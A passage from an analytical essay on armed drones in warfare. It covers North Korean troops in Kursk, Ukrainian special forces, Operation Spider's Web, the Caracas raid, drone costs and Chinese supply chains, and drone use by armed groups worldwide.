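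Much of the argument over whether drones are a "revolution" is about what the word means. Mandle requires a change in who wins wars. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* does too, and argues that technology alone is unlikely to produce the necessary victories. For Smith, a change in how soldiers die and what it costs to kill them is enough. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, falls in between. According to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, he thinks drones have "revolutionized the close fight" but sees limits to how far they can replace manoeuvre by larger forces. The cases from Ukraine fit O'Hanlon's view better than either of the bolder ones.

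Davis asks how anyone can attack at all. An army needs many troops in one place to take a position and defend it afterwards, but on a battlefield full of cheap drones, massed troops draw attacks from all of them. His answer combines Hughes's salvo model with Lanchester's law. While enemy drones are active, the salvo model applies and troops should spread out. Once the attacker has suppressed those drones, Lanchester's law applies again, and the troops should concentrate, take the objective quickly and disperse. Davis compares this brief opening to McRaven's relative superiority, and thinks ordinary units now need such superiority as much as raiders do.

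The evidence supports him fairly well. Near Volodymyrivka the Russians spread out but never suppressed the Ukrainian defences, and they lost half their vehicles. In Vivaldi the Ukrainians suppressed the Russian drones first, and their armour got through. The 28 robots suggest that his argument applies to machines too, because a crowd of robots is as easy to see from the air as a crowd of soldiers. Losing 28 robots hurts Ukraine far less than losing 28 soldiers, though, and Ukraine can try again as long as it still has factories, operators and a Starlink connection.

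## How special forces and other elite troops have fared under drones

North Korea sent about 11,000 soldiers to Russia's Kursk region in the autumn of 2024 to help drive out Ukrainian troops who had crossed the border that August. Most of the soldiers reportedly belonged to the Storm Corps, which trains for raids and sabotage behind enemy lines. They lost thousands of men within weeks, withdrew, and came back in February 2025 with different tactics. Their deployment is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how elite soldiers cope with drones they have never faced before. Its main weakness is that drones were only one of several things the soldiers were unprepared for.

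### What the Storm Corps had trained for

North Korea's Storm Corps grew out of a force built around the unit that raided the South Korean president's residence in 1968, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deployment of Special Forces 'Storm Corps' to North Korea's Choe Jeong*. It has ten brigades, including light infantry, assault troops and snipers, and outsiders estimate its strength at 40,000 to 80,000. Business Insider cites a South Korean figure of 200,000, but that is probably the size of all North Korea's special operations forces. *North Korea Joins Russia's War Against Ukraine* (Hird, Shats and O'Neil, 2024) gives about the same number for those forces.

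Sources disagree about how elite the North Korean soldiers sent to Russia are. Kang (2025), in *Who are the North Korean Soldiers Deployed to Russia?*, recalls joining their corps in the late 1990s and calls its members "not much different from regular soldiers", chosen mainly for health and strength. Fuel was scarce, so recruits practised parachuting by jumping from 150-metre steel towers and made one real jump a year. They also had to learn to endure group beatings. Chun In-bum, a retired South Korean general quoted by Egypt Independent, compares some of the corps to the US Navy SEALs. He describes the rest as light infantry and snipers, and says all of them are fitter, better trained and more motivated than the average North Korean soldier. Kang's memories are more than twenty years old, and Chun never served in the corps. Another former member told Business Insider that the men in Russia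 did not seem to be its top tier.

The North Korean troops had also trained for a different kind of war. Euromaidan Press' *North Korean “Storm” elite troops face heavy losses in Ukraine* (2024) cites a South Korean analyst who said they prepared for city fighting and for infiltration by sea, by air or through Korea's mountains, and had little practice in trench warfare on flat, open ground. Many had missed part of that training because they spent the pandemic guarding the Chinese border. They then spent a few weeks in Russia, where they learned some basic Russian terms such as "open fire" and presumably took a crash course on drones.

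### The first attacks

The North Korean troops began large attacks in mid-December. Ukrainian drone pilots watched groups of 20 or 30 men cross open fields together, and Korea Daily's *North Korean troops return to Russian front lines* describes foot attacks by 100 to 200 at a time. A Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025), *The Battlefield Lessons North Korea Has Learned Fighting Ukraine*, adds that they had no artillery, drones or armoured vehicles in support. At least some also had no radios, and their officers shouted orders, which revealed their positions to the Ukrainians.

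The North Korean troops seemed at first not to understand what a drone could do to them. Ukrainian soldiers told the American broadcaster NPR, in an article carried by GBH (2025), that Russian troops scattered when they heard a heavy bomber drone, while the North Koreans "simply continued carrying out their task". At night some wore foil ponchos meant to hide their body heat from thermal cameras, but the Ukrainians could still see them from far away, perhaps because the ponchos were faulty or worn wrongly.

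These soldiers had many of the qualities that selection is supposed to produce. The Ukrainians found them fast, fit, disciplined and accurate with a rifle, and saw them risk their lives to recover their dead. But their discipline put them in more danger when their orders were bad, because they obeyed when less disciplined troops would have run for the trees.

### Counting the losses

Every estimate of North Korean casualties comes from a government with a stake in the war or in Korea. Kyiv Independent's *'They've overcome the shock'* gives the Ukrainian and South Korean figures for January 2025, and Newsday gives the South Korean figure for April. The later estimates are in Kyiv Independent's *North Korean losses exceed 6,000 in Russia's Kursk Oblast, UK intelligence reports* and two 2026 Ukrainska Pravda articles, *About 6,000 North Korean troops killed or wounded in war against Ukraine*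 and *Over 7,000 North Korean troops killed or wounded in Russia's war*.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Killed | Killed or wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | Ukraine's president | Not given | 4,000 |
| Mid-January 2025 | South Korean intelligence | 300 | 3,000 |
| End of April 2025 | South Korean intelligence | 600 | 4,700 |
| June 2025 | British intelligence | Not given | Over 6,000 |
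| February 2026 | South Korean intelligence | Not given | About 6,000 |
| April 2026 | Ukrainian official, citing intelligence | 2,251 | 7,058 |

GBH's article adds to the confusion about casualties by saying that 4,700 North Koreans died. The South Korean figure it copied included the wounded.

The best evidence on deaths comes from North Korea. In April 2026 it opened a memorial in Pyongyang, and an NK News analysis cited by KRDO found 2,288 names on its walls. The early South Korean figures for deaths were almost certainly too low, because a government has little reason to invent dead soldiers of its own and most of the fighting in Kursk was over by the time South Korea counted 600. Ukraine's figure of 2,251 is close to the memorial's, but Ukraine published it three days after the memorial opened, so the two counts may not be independent.

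Ukraine says 14,061 North Koreans had served by April 2026, which would mean that half became casualties and about one in six died. In August a Ukrainian intelligence official put the total at 25,000, counting later arrivals and rotations, according to 황 (2026), in *우크라 정보당국 "러 배치 북한군 8500명⋯드론부대도 포함*. That total would lower the casualty rate to 28 per cent, but many of the extra soldiers presumably arrived after the heavy fighting and never faced comparable danger.

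### How much of this the drones did

None of these totals separates drones from shells, bullets and mines. The memorial's gravestones and urns reportedly give a cause of death, but they don't reliably show how many soldiers drones killed. Gwak (2026), in *North Korea and Russia Began Troop Deployment Negotiations in 2023*, relays one anonymous visitor's estimate that more than half of the dead blew themselves up and that drones killed many others. North Korea's leader has publicly praised soldiers who killed themselves to avoid capture, so officials had a reason to record deaths as suicides. The categories also overlap. A soldier who killed himself with a grenade after a drone crippled him counts as a suicide at the memorial, although he would probably have lived without the drone strike.

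Drones were sometimes hardly needed, as one early battle shows. In mid-December a nine-person Ukrainian special forces team, fighting alongside other Ukrainian soldiers, held off a North Korean attack across a valley for about eight hours. The Journal's account, in Low, describes a gun battle, with men running forward and shouting, and doesn't mention drones. The Ukrainians counted 21 North Koreans killed and 40 wounded. That count comes from one side, but it is plausible because machine guns have inflicted such losses on infantry in the open since 1914. The team ran low on ammunition and had to retreat, but all nine members got out.

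Elsewhere drones and artillery worked together. A Ukrainian surveillance commander told NPR that the large groups were easy targets for artillery, and that operators then hunted the survivors with FPV drones. Without drones, some of those men would have escaped the FPV attacks and others the shelling, because the gunners would have had more trouble finding them, but marching in groups of 30 would still have been a bad idea.

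Poor communication made things worse for the North Koreans. Documents taken from their dead show that they needed Russian intelligence on where Ukrainian drones and guns were, and struggled to get it. But the language barrier can't have been the main cause of their losses, because Russian troops in Kursk had no such barrier and also suffered badly. According to the Journal, Russia sent in the North Koreans after it had lost thousands of men, many from its own elite units, in "wasteful assaults". British intelligence blamed large attacks on foot for the North Korean losses too. Most likely, commanders' choice of frontal assaults did the most damage, and drones made those assaults much deadlier than they would have been twenty years earlier.

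The fighting in Kursk is limited evidence about special forces, because Russia took men trained to infiltrate in small numbers and used them as ordinary assault infantry. It didn't test whether a dozen of them, moving at night towards a radar station, would have got through.

### The return in small groups

The North Koreans left the front in January and returned about a month later. They now attacked in smaller units, though reports differ on their size. Korea Daily reports about 50 men. 38 North's *North Korea's Military Intervention in Kursk* describes units of 20 to 30 that sent six men forward at a time, and a Ukrainian commander told the Journal that he saw groups of three to five. The North Koreans also set up observation posts to watch for drones. According to 38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* (2026), they seem to have improved their camouflage as well and turned to shotguns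 after jammers proved ineffective.

One method the North Koreans used against drones had one man attract the drone and two shoot it. 38 North's earlier article calls this clumsy and its results disastrous, and reports that North Koreans trying to hit drones ended up shooting at one another. But a Ukrainian pilot, who had no obvious reason to flatter them, told NPR that they "shot down my drones multiple times". The method probably worked when calm, accurate shooters faced a single drone, and failed when several arrived or the men panicked.

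The South Korean figures suggest that losses slowed. South Korea counted 3,000 casualties after about a month of heavy fighting and another 1,700 by the end of April. The Ukrainians had mostly left Kursk by mid-March, so most of those 1,700 casualties probably occurred within six weeks. That would be about 1,100 a month, a drop of more than 60 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because South Korea later raised its total to about 6,000 without saying when the extra casualties occurred.

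Smaller groups don't fully explain the North Koreans' success in February. Russian artillery, glide bombs and explosive drones, including fibre-optic ones, supported them. Russia had also moved some of its best drone crews to the region, where they attacked Ukrainian supply roads. The Ukrainian defenders therefore faced more threats and probably had fewer drones to send. The attackers were also still numerous. At the village of Sverdlikovo they came in small groups, but according to the Ukrainian commander, whole battalions of them were attacking a single company.

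The same commander, Captain Oleh Shyriaiev, thinks Russia could not have retaken the area without these troops. His regiment lost ground to them, so he has some motive to rate them highly, but his view fits the rest of the evidence. They completed their mission, but with losses that few other armies would accept among special forces.

North Korea has since tried to keep what its troops learned. RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence* says the army has rewritten its combat manuals and moved from whole-battalion manoeuvres towards small teams backed by drone-guided artillery. According to a military source cited by Daily NK, the Storm Corps has lengthened basic training from six months to 15. By August 2026 about 400 of the North Koreans in Russia were drone operators, according to Ukrainian intelligence. 38 North's later article cautions that the lessons may be limited to infantry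 tactics, since North Korea's pilots, gunners and supply units do not appear to have taken part.

### Ukraine's special forces become drone crews

Ukraine's special forces suffered heavy casualties in the first year of the full-scale war, when drones were still fairly scarce. American and other NATO instructors had trained them since 2015 for reconnaissance, raids and work with resistance groups. Meredith (2025), in *Building Strategic Lethality*, writes that commanders used them extensively because they were well trained and well equipped. By early 2023 the special forces had lost so many people that Ukraine asked for a quick supply of assault troops similar to US Army Rangers. The instructors cut the course from five months to six weeks and concentrated on small-unit tactics, breaching defences and clearing trenches. As in Kursk, commanders had used scarce specialists as infantry, but this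 time drones were not the main cause of the losses.

Over the next two years, drones changed the work of special forces. Open Forum's *Special forces in Ukraine* quotes a former US special operator, identified only as Xen, who trained Ukrainians in 2020 and returned in early 2024. He says all the special forces snipers he had trained were now flying drones of some kind. A sniper who fires from one or two kilometres away now reveals his position to the drones that constantly watch the front, and soon draws an attack by another drone or a shell. Xen says the snipers he trained now strike targets 30 to 300 kilometres away.

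Teams that still attack on foot do so with their own drones overhead. Before they enter a trench, a drone must check that the way is clear, and it stays above them while they advance. They carry less so they can cross open ground quickly, and heavy bomber drones bring more ammunition if they run short. Some of their targets are Russian infiltrators who have gathered in a village and have little food and few weapons. The main danger in clearing them out is Russian drones that can reach the team.

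Evacuating the wounded has also become harder. Ukrainian medics once relied on hospitals close to a quiet front line and were reluctant to open a blocked airway through the neck themselves. Meredith reports that American instructors, who could not work inside Ukraine, taught the procedure by video, and that civilian partners supplied 3D printers to make practice kits. He says later assessments showed that more of the wounded survived, but he gives no figures.

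At Pokrovsk, special forces spent part of their effort improving ordinary infantry. Bryan Pickens, a former Green Beret who has fought in Ukraine, told Open Forum that one regiment would send three teams to a sector where it expected a Russian offensive. One trained the infantry and helped it build up its own drone units, another flew drones against the Russians, and the third waited in reserve. US Special Forces teach much the same approach for working with foreign militias.

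Pickens credits this work with holding Pokrovsk two years longer than people expected. No one could know that, because regular brigades, artillery and minefields were also defending the city. Many commentators had wrongly predicted that it would fall in 2024, but Russian troops were already getting through its lines in the fog of November 2025. Teaching may still have been the best use of scarce experts, because a dozen of them can train far more drone crews than they could form themselves.

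Most of this account comes from interviews with a few veterans. Xen, Pickens and a New Zealander called Obi are all foreigners who chose to fight in or work with Ukrainian units and admire them. Xen's remark about snipers applies only to those he trained. Ukraine hasn't published how many of its special forces now fly drones, or how those crews' casualties compare with those of teams on foot.

### Operation Spider's Web

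On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries near the runways. One base was about 4,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How U.S. Special Forces Must Posture for Deep Area Operations* puts the number at roughly 150, which may include some that never took off.

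The damage is also in dispute. CSIS reports that Zelensky said the drones knocked out more than 30 per cent of the bombers that Russia could use against Ukrainian cities. Other Ukrainian claims put the total at more than 40 aircraft. Two US officials told Reuters that week that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Even the US estimate would be a remarkable result for drones that cost a tiny fraction of one bomber's price.

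In Spider's Web, drones carried out the attack itself, which used to be the most dangerous part of a raid. In 1942 British special forces attacked German airfields in Egypt in person and had to get away afterwards. The Spider's Web pilots controlled their drones remotely through Russia's telecommunications networks, with onboard software to help when the connection failed. People still did the preparation, spending about 18 months studying the bases, choosing the aircraft, moving the drones across Russia and keeping the plan secret.

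The Irregular Warfare Initiative's argument that Ukraine risked only cheap equipment, even if the plan had failed, is true of the attack itself but not of the preparation. Russia would have imprisoned or killed any agents it caught. The hauliers who carried the drones did not know what was in their loads, so they ran a risk they had not agreed to.

The operation was possible because bombers are large, stand in the open, and are worth attacking even if a drone only burns a wing. It also depended on surprise, and guards at air bases now know to look for lorries. A similar plan might work better against the radar station in the first section's example than sending twelve people on foot, if somebody could get the drones close enough.

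### The raid on Caracas

Seven months later, on 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and his wife at a compound in Caracas and took them away to face trial in New York. A drone might have killed Maduro for far less money, but it could not have captured him for trial.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a press conference that day that more than 150 aircraft had taken off from 20 bases on land and at sea. They included fighters, bombers, early-warning planes, electronic warfare planes and drones. While helicopters carried the raiders in low over the water, other aircraft disabled Venezuelan air defences, and the military's cyber and space commands helped clear a path. President Donald Trump suggested that the United States had also turned off most of the city's lights. The planners had spent months studying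 where Maduro slept and how he moved, and the raiders had rehearsed.

The defenders hit one helicopter, which kept flying, and no American died. Cuba said the raid killed 32 of its officers, who were in Venezuela to help protect Maduro. The raiders returned to the sea about two and a half hours after reaching the compound, a long time to hold what McRaven called relative superiority.

So the raid is good evidence that trained people can still do this work, but only weak evidence that they can do it when the enemy has many drones. Venezuela had a far lower density of drone crews than Russia and Ukraine keep along their front, and the Americans controlled the air. A few dozen FPV pilots near the compound, with working radio links, would have seriously threatened helicopters landing in a known place. Jamming might have stopped radio-controlled drones, but not fibre-optic ones. The raid also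 used about as many aircraft as it later took to recover two airmen from Iran, a force beyond the means of almost every other country.

### Tasks that still need people on the spot

Robots have improved quickly, but special forces raids are still difficult for them, partly because a raid leaves little room for error. A robot that goes through the wrong door in a hostage rescue may not get another chance, whereas a factory robot that drops a part can usually pick it up again. If a raid has ten steps that must all work the first time, a robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete the raid only about six times in ten. At 60 per cent a step, it would succeed less than once in a hundred tries.

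Soldiers can already surrender to drones. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone and followed it to Ukrainian lines. Capturing someone who refuses to surrender is much harder, as the Ukrainians found when they wanted a living North Korean to prove to their allies that North Korean troops were in Kursk. One wounded man climbed a fence and outran soldiers in their fifties, then blew himself up when they cornered him. Another collapsed from blood loss and died on the way to treatment, although a medic had bandaged him. The Ukrainians captured two others alive after talking them out of suicide. Such captures took speed, restraint, first aid and persuasion, often within a few minutes. A robot could still help by blocking an exit or by carrying a prisoner once someone has searched and tied him.

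**Hostage rescue.** Rescuers have to tell a hostage from a captor in a dark room, when the captor may be holding the hostage in front of him. They also have to get through doors, climb stairs and bring out people who may be hurt or too frightened to move. Small drones can search the building first, as they did in the Florida contest, and ground robots already carry casualties in Ukraine. Using them could spare rescuers some of the worst danger. Entry itself still requires people, at least on the evidence of late 2026. Human rescuers fail often enough that a robot could replace them without being perfect, but nobody has shown one that comes close.

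Special forces have long hidden near targets to watch, check and report on them, but this work is shifting away from people. The Irregular Warfare Initiative thinks remote sensors can now do it well enough in many cases. People are still useful where sensors can't see, such as inside a building, or where the question is what somebody intends to do. They also have to reach the target, which is why the Polish soldiers in Bavaria spent their exercise slipping past villages and cameras.

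**Work with local forces.** A team deep in hostile territory first needs local help. Irregular Warfare Initiative estimates that an enemy's ground surveillance may extend more than 150 kilometres inside its border, while a high-altitude parachute jump covers only 20 to 40 kilometres. For the rest of the journey, the team depends on people who will risk their lives to lend a lorry or a spare room. The Initiative recommends sending one to three people ahead to build a network of such helpers over a long period, and only then bringing in a full detachment.

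A better walking robot would not help much with any of this, but language models might, because they can translate, plan lessons and teach somebody to repair a drone. The American medical instructors showed that advisers can sometimes work remotely, and a reliable portable translator might have helped the North Koreans in Kursk, who knew only a few words of Russian. But a farmer deciding whether to hide a foreign soldier wants to know whether that soldier's side will still be there in a month, and he is more likely to believe somebody who is sharing the danger.

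## How easily armed drone components can be bought and who has used them

Many armed groups that could not train a special forces detachment can buy drones, because almost all the parts of a small armed drone are also sold to civilians. Film-makers, farmers and hobbyists use the same kinds of frames, motors, batteries, cameras, radios and small computers, and volunteers publish free flight software that anyone can download. Officials call such goods dual-use. Explosives are an exception, because most countries require a licence to make, sell or store them.

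Any control on drone parts also affects civilians, because many of the same parts are used in civilian products. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, reports that Ukraine's bomber drones closely follow the design of agricultural ones, and that drone batteries use the same kind of cells as electric cars. China alone had an estimated 251,000 farm drones in 2024. A customs officer inspecting a box of motors can't tell whether they will be used for farming or for war, and the dealer who ordered them may not know either.

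### What a drone costs

Some FPV drones cost less than $500. Tollast warns that this price often leaves out labour, the pilot's goggles, the ground controller and the explosive. People who quote it also tend to forget how many drones are lost to jamming, bad weather and pilot error. The other prices he gives vary widely.

| Drone | Reported price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap FPV drone in Ukraine | Under $500 | Often little more than the aircraft |
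| FPV drone in the US Army's 2026 budget | About $5,800 | One-sixth of a six-drone set with goggles and controller |
| Chinese camera drone with a thermal sensor, 2022 | About $5,000 | Aircraft and controller |
| American drone of similar endurance, 2022 | $14,800 | Aircraft and controller |

The American camera drone had a more sensitive thermal sensor, a tougher body and strongly encrypted links, so avoiding Chinese parts explains only part of its higher price. Tollast found that some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones, and an American manufacturer told him that it would struggle to match Ukrainian prices without making far more drones.

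Armies seldom publish the full cost of training a special forces soldier, and any figure depends on whether it includes pay, flying time and the candidates who fail. If it were $1 million, the same money would buy 2,000 FPV drones at $500 each, or about 170 at the US Army's price. Ukraine's rough average in 2025 was ten drones for each soldier hit, or $5,000 to $58,000 worth of drones. On those figures, the drones would cost less than the soldier's training even if that training had cost only $100,000.

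That average presumably reflects attacks on ordinary infantry whom drone crews had already found. If a well-hidden team took twenty times as many drones per soldier, the cost at American prices would be about $1.2 million, and the advantage would disappear. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training, paying and protecting the drone crews.

A soldier can use the same training on many missions, but an FPV drone is used up in one flight, so a commander choosing how to attack the radar station should compare the expected losses from each method. Using up fifty drones would cost between $25,000 and $290,000. If each of twelve soldiers had a one-in-ten chance of dying, the expected loss of training would be $1.2 million, not counting the value of their lives. The expected loss is therefore much lower with drones, if they can do the job.

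### Ukraine's output and China's share of it

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to Molloy. She calls this a 900 per cent increase, but it is 900-fold. She also writes that the industry could double its output in 2026 with enough foreign money and "potentially" reach 20 million, which would be more than four times the 2025 figure.

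The figure of 4.5 million may be a target that people came to repeat as an actual total, since Tollast gives the same number as Ukraine's goal for purchases in 2025. Azhnyuk, the guidance-software founder whom Smith interviewed, put the year's production at 4 million. The army used roughly 2.4 million that year, according to Molloy's figures. Stocks, training and faulty drones could account for some of the difference.

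Even the lowest of these numbers is far more than Western armies were buying. The British Army received 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025 and the US military ordered 10,000 that year, which together would have lasted Ukraine about two days.

China made this growth possible by supplying about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones, counting both parts and complete aircraft. In 2022 Ukraine imported about 530,000 drones, 97 per cent of them from China, according to Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study that combines customs data with a survey of 30 manufacturers. Ukraine's defence ministry says domestic companies assembled 95 per cent of the drones it supplied in 2024. But in the first five months of that year, China still provided 88.9 per cent of Ukraine's imported drone components by value.

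By the first half of 2025 that share had fallen to about 38 per cent, and most of the rest came from the European Union. However, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported some Chinese components. Ukrainian firms also buy Chinese goods through dealers in other countries, including EU members, so some of the parts counted as European may have been made in China.

The customs figures also seem to miss much of the trade. In 2024, Ukraine's recorded component imports were worth $135 million, and it produced about 2.2 million drones. That is about $62 per drone, which seems too little for aircraft that typically cost several hundred dollars and contain mostly foreign electronics. Many motors and batteries probably enter Ukraine under other customs headings. The fall from 88.9 to 38 per cent therefore covers only part of the trade, and the rest may have changed less.

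Ukrainian companies can build frames, radios and some motors, but they still depend on imported magnets, lithium and chips. Ukraine's tax rules have also encouraged imports of finished components. Companies can import these free of value added tax but pay it on the raw materials they need to make the same components, so importing a Chinese motor can be cheaper than building one. This complaint comes from the Snake Island Institute, which worked with the industry's trade association. The association wants investment in Ukrainian factories, but the complaint is specific enough to check.

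### What investigators find in downed drones

Customs records show only what importers declared, but investigators who take apart downed drones can see which components the manufacturer used. Markings on the components often reveal who made them and when. Most such investigations concern Russia's long-range drones.

Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, that it found in May 2025. Chinese companies had made 60 to 65 per cent of its electronic components, overtaking American companies as the largest source, according to Romanenko (2025) in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports a Kyiv think-tank's finding that Chinese parts only narrowly outnumbered American ones across the Russian drones that Ukraine brought down that year, with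 Swiss parts third. Both findings could be right, because the first covers a single type of drone and the second covers a mixture.

Russian drones still contain Western parts. In March 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that investigators had found hundreds of thousands of German components in Russian drones (Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026), in *Ukraine war*). The Kyiv Independent obtained Ukrainian intelligence files on several Geran-2s and found American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese components. Some dated from 2024 and 2025, well after the main sanctions began, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

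A chip's label identifies the company that made it, but not who sold it to Russia. The chip may have passed through several dealers, and the manufacturer may have known only the first. The same caution applies to Chinese parts.

### Armed groups and criminal organisations

ACLED, which monitors conflicts around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to December 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). The count includes insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels, and 58 of the groups first used drones in attacks in 2025. ACLED recorded drone use by such groups in at least 17 countries that year.

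War on the Rocks, an American defence website, reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups took place in the Middle East and North Africa. That is hard to reconcile with ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which counts more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in Myanmar since December 2021. If those were less than a tenth of the total, non-state groups would have carried out more than 21,000 strikes worldwide. The two sources probably cover different years or count different things.

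In Myanmar, the groups fighting the military government that took power in 2021 had no jets or helicopters, so drones were their only air power. They began with camera drones and farm drones, then learned to assemble their own from commercial parts. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones to the availability of those parts, open-source knowledge and networks through which groups taught one another.

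Larger attacks still took a lot of work. In November 2024 resistance groups sent 24 drones against an air base and an army base at Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. ACLED says the groups had planned for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack. The military copied their methods. By May 2025 its drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians.

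*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) records 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in the Sahel and neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The jihadist coalition JNIM carried out the most attacks. It now mainly uses drones that drop a munition and return, so it can reuse them. The Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, attacks less often but with more skill. On 11 March 2026 it claimed to have sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second.

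Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, rather than of skill, probably prevents these groups from doing more damage. That conclusion rests on their modelling, but it fits JNIM's preference for reusable aircraft. It also suggests that making drones harder to buy could limit such groups more than it would limit a state.

**Latin America.** Colombia's defence ministry recorded 61 drone attacks on its forces in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a report by the UN Mine Action Service. ACLED's counts are lower, at 38 and 149, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The gap may be partly because ACLED counts several strikes on the same place in one day as a single event. Attacks increased several times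 over in both counts.

The number of people harmed by drones is less clear. UNMAS attributes a rise in Colombian military casualties, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, to drones. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so these totals must include other causes. Individual cases are better evidence, such as a July 2025 drone attack that killed a child and injured 11 other civilians during a clash between two armed groups in the town of Tibú.

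ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them between January 2025 and late August 2026. Experts quoted by CNN's Amaya in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* say that criminal groups can essentially buy the aircraft online. The experts she consulted knew of no case in which organised crime in the region had used one-way attack drones. The groups mostly use drones to watch rivals and police, smuggle goods and drop explosives.

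In Haiti, the security forces have killed the most people with drones. Human Rights Watch, cited by Amaya, counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 operations against gangs between March 2025 and January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members.

Yemen's Houthis are a different case because a state supplies them. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* describes more than 800 missile and drone components from ships intercepted in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds continuing supply from Iran. Many of the components have civilian uses, but the group did not have to shop for them or work out how to combine them, so its arsenal is poor evidence of what anyone could build from goods on open sale.

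None of these accounts establishes that an armed group let a drone choose its own target. UNMAS describes the Colombian drones as mainly remotely operated. In Myanmar, resistance drones often crash, hover or fly home when the army jams them, which shows that they still depend on their pilots. ACLED writes that the Myanmar military's one-way drones "hover, identify targets, and then launch their own attacks", but a person watching the video could be identifying the targets. Many reports called the attack at Gao a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but acknowledge that the attack doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to be autonomous and to communicate with one another in flight.

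The attacks at Gao and Meiktila each involved about two dozen drones. An attack with several dozen, as in the radar-station example, would therefore be large for most armed groups but ordinary for Ukraine or Russia.

### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film about what cheap autonomous drones might do. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that use facial recognition to find and kill their targets, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. At the end Russell tells viewers that the film shows the results of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He argued mainly that if a weapon needs no operator, one person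 can launch as many as he can afford, so a small group could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction.

That December, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, replied that every military technology has a countermeasure. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and that layered defences could deal with drones that blast a way in for others. He also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building crude versions. Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

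The film's assumption about price has proved realistic, though for larger drones than it showed. At $500 each, $25 million would buy 50,000 FPV drones. But at CSIS's rate of three to six people per drone, launching them all at once would take 150,000 to 300,000 people. Russell's argument depends on software replacing those people, which has not happened yet. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people in Ukraine still make the lethal decisions, while software mainly speeds up analysis, navigation and the final approach. No public case resembles the film's central scene, in which drones use facial recognition to hunt individuals.

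Defences have appeared, as Scharre predicted. Tollast cites a Russian tank with so much added protection that Ukraine reportedly used 60 drones to destroy it. But drones have become the main cause of casualties in Ukraine despite chicken wire and jammers. Elsewhere, most of the bases attacked in the Sahel had no working countermeasures, and civilians in Colombia often have no warning except the sound of the propellers.

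Both men were therefore partly right. Drones became cheap and plentiful, and hundreds of armed groups obtained them, but a shortage of operators still limits how many they can use at once. Software could remove that limit faster than factories could build more drones, because copying a program costs almost nothing, so the lack of such an attack so far is only modestly reassuring.

### China's export limits

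China banned sales of certain long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine in June 2023, required export licences for a range of equipment that September, and extended its controls to many ordinary drone parts in September 2024. Its stated aim was to keep Chinese products out of the war.

The limits raised costs and caused delays for Ukraine. The Snake Island Institute reports that some components had tripled in price by February 2024, and that by mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking at least double for many items. Twelve of the 30 manufacturers in its survey complained of delays from China. One company's chief executive said that buying through a third country added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price, and that the lost time was a bigger problem. Ukraine's output still grew rapidly over the same period.

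Russia seems to have found it easier than Ukraine to buy from China. In the first half of 2024, China's direct drone sales to Russia were worth 72 times its direct sales to Ukraine, according to Tollast. That ratio exaggerates the difference in supply, since Ukraine bought mostly through intermediaries, but other evidence points the same way. When Nordsint (2026), working with the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, posed as a Russian customer seeking parts for military use, several Chinese manufacturers were willing to sell components that China's own rules prohibit them from exporting for that purpose. The Snake Island Institute adds that Russian buyers have acquired whole factories and production lines in China, though it relies on the accounts of two Ukrainian manufacturers. One had hoped to buy a motor factory's entire output, but the Russians bought the factory first. The other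 found motors easier to order once a large Russian customer began making its own.

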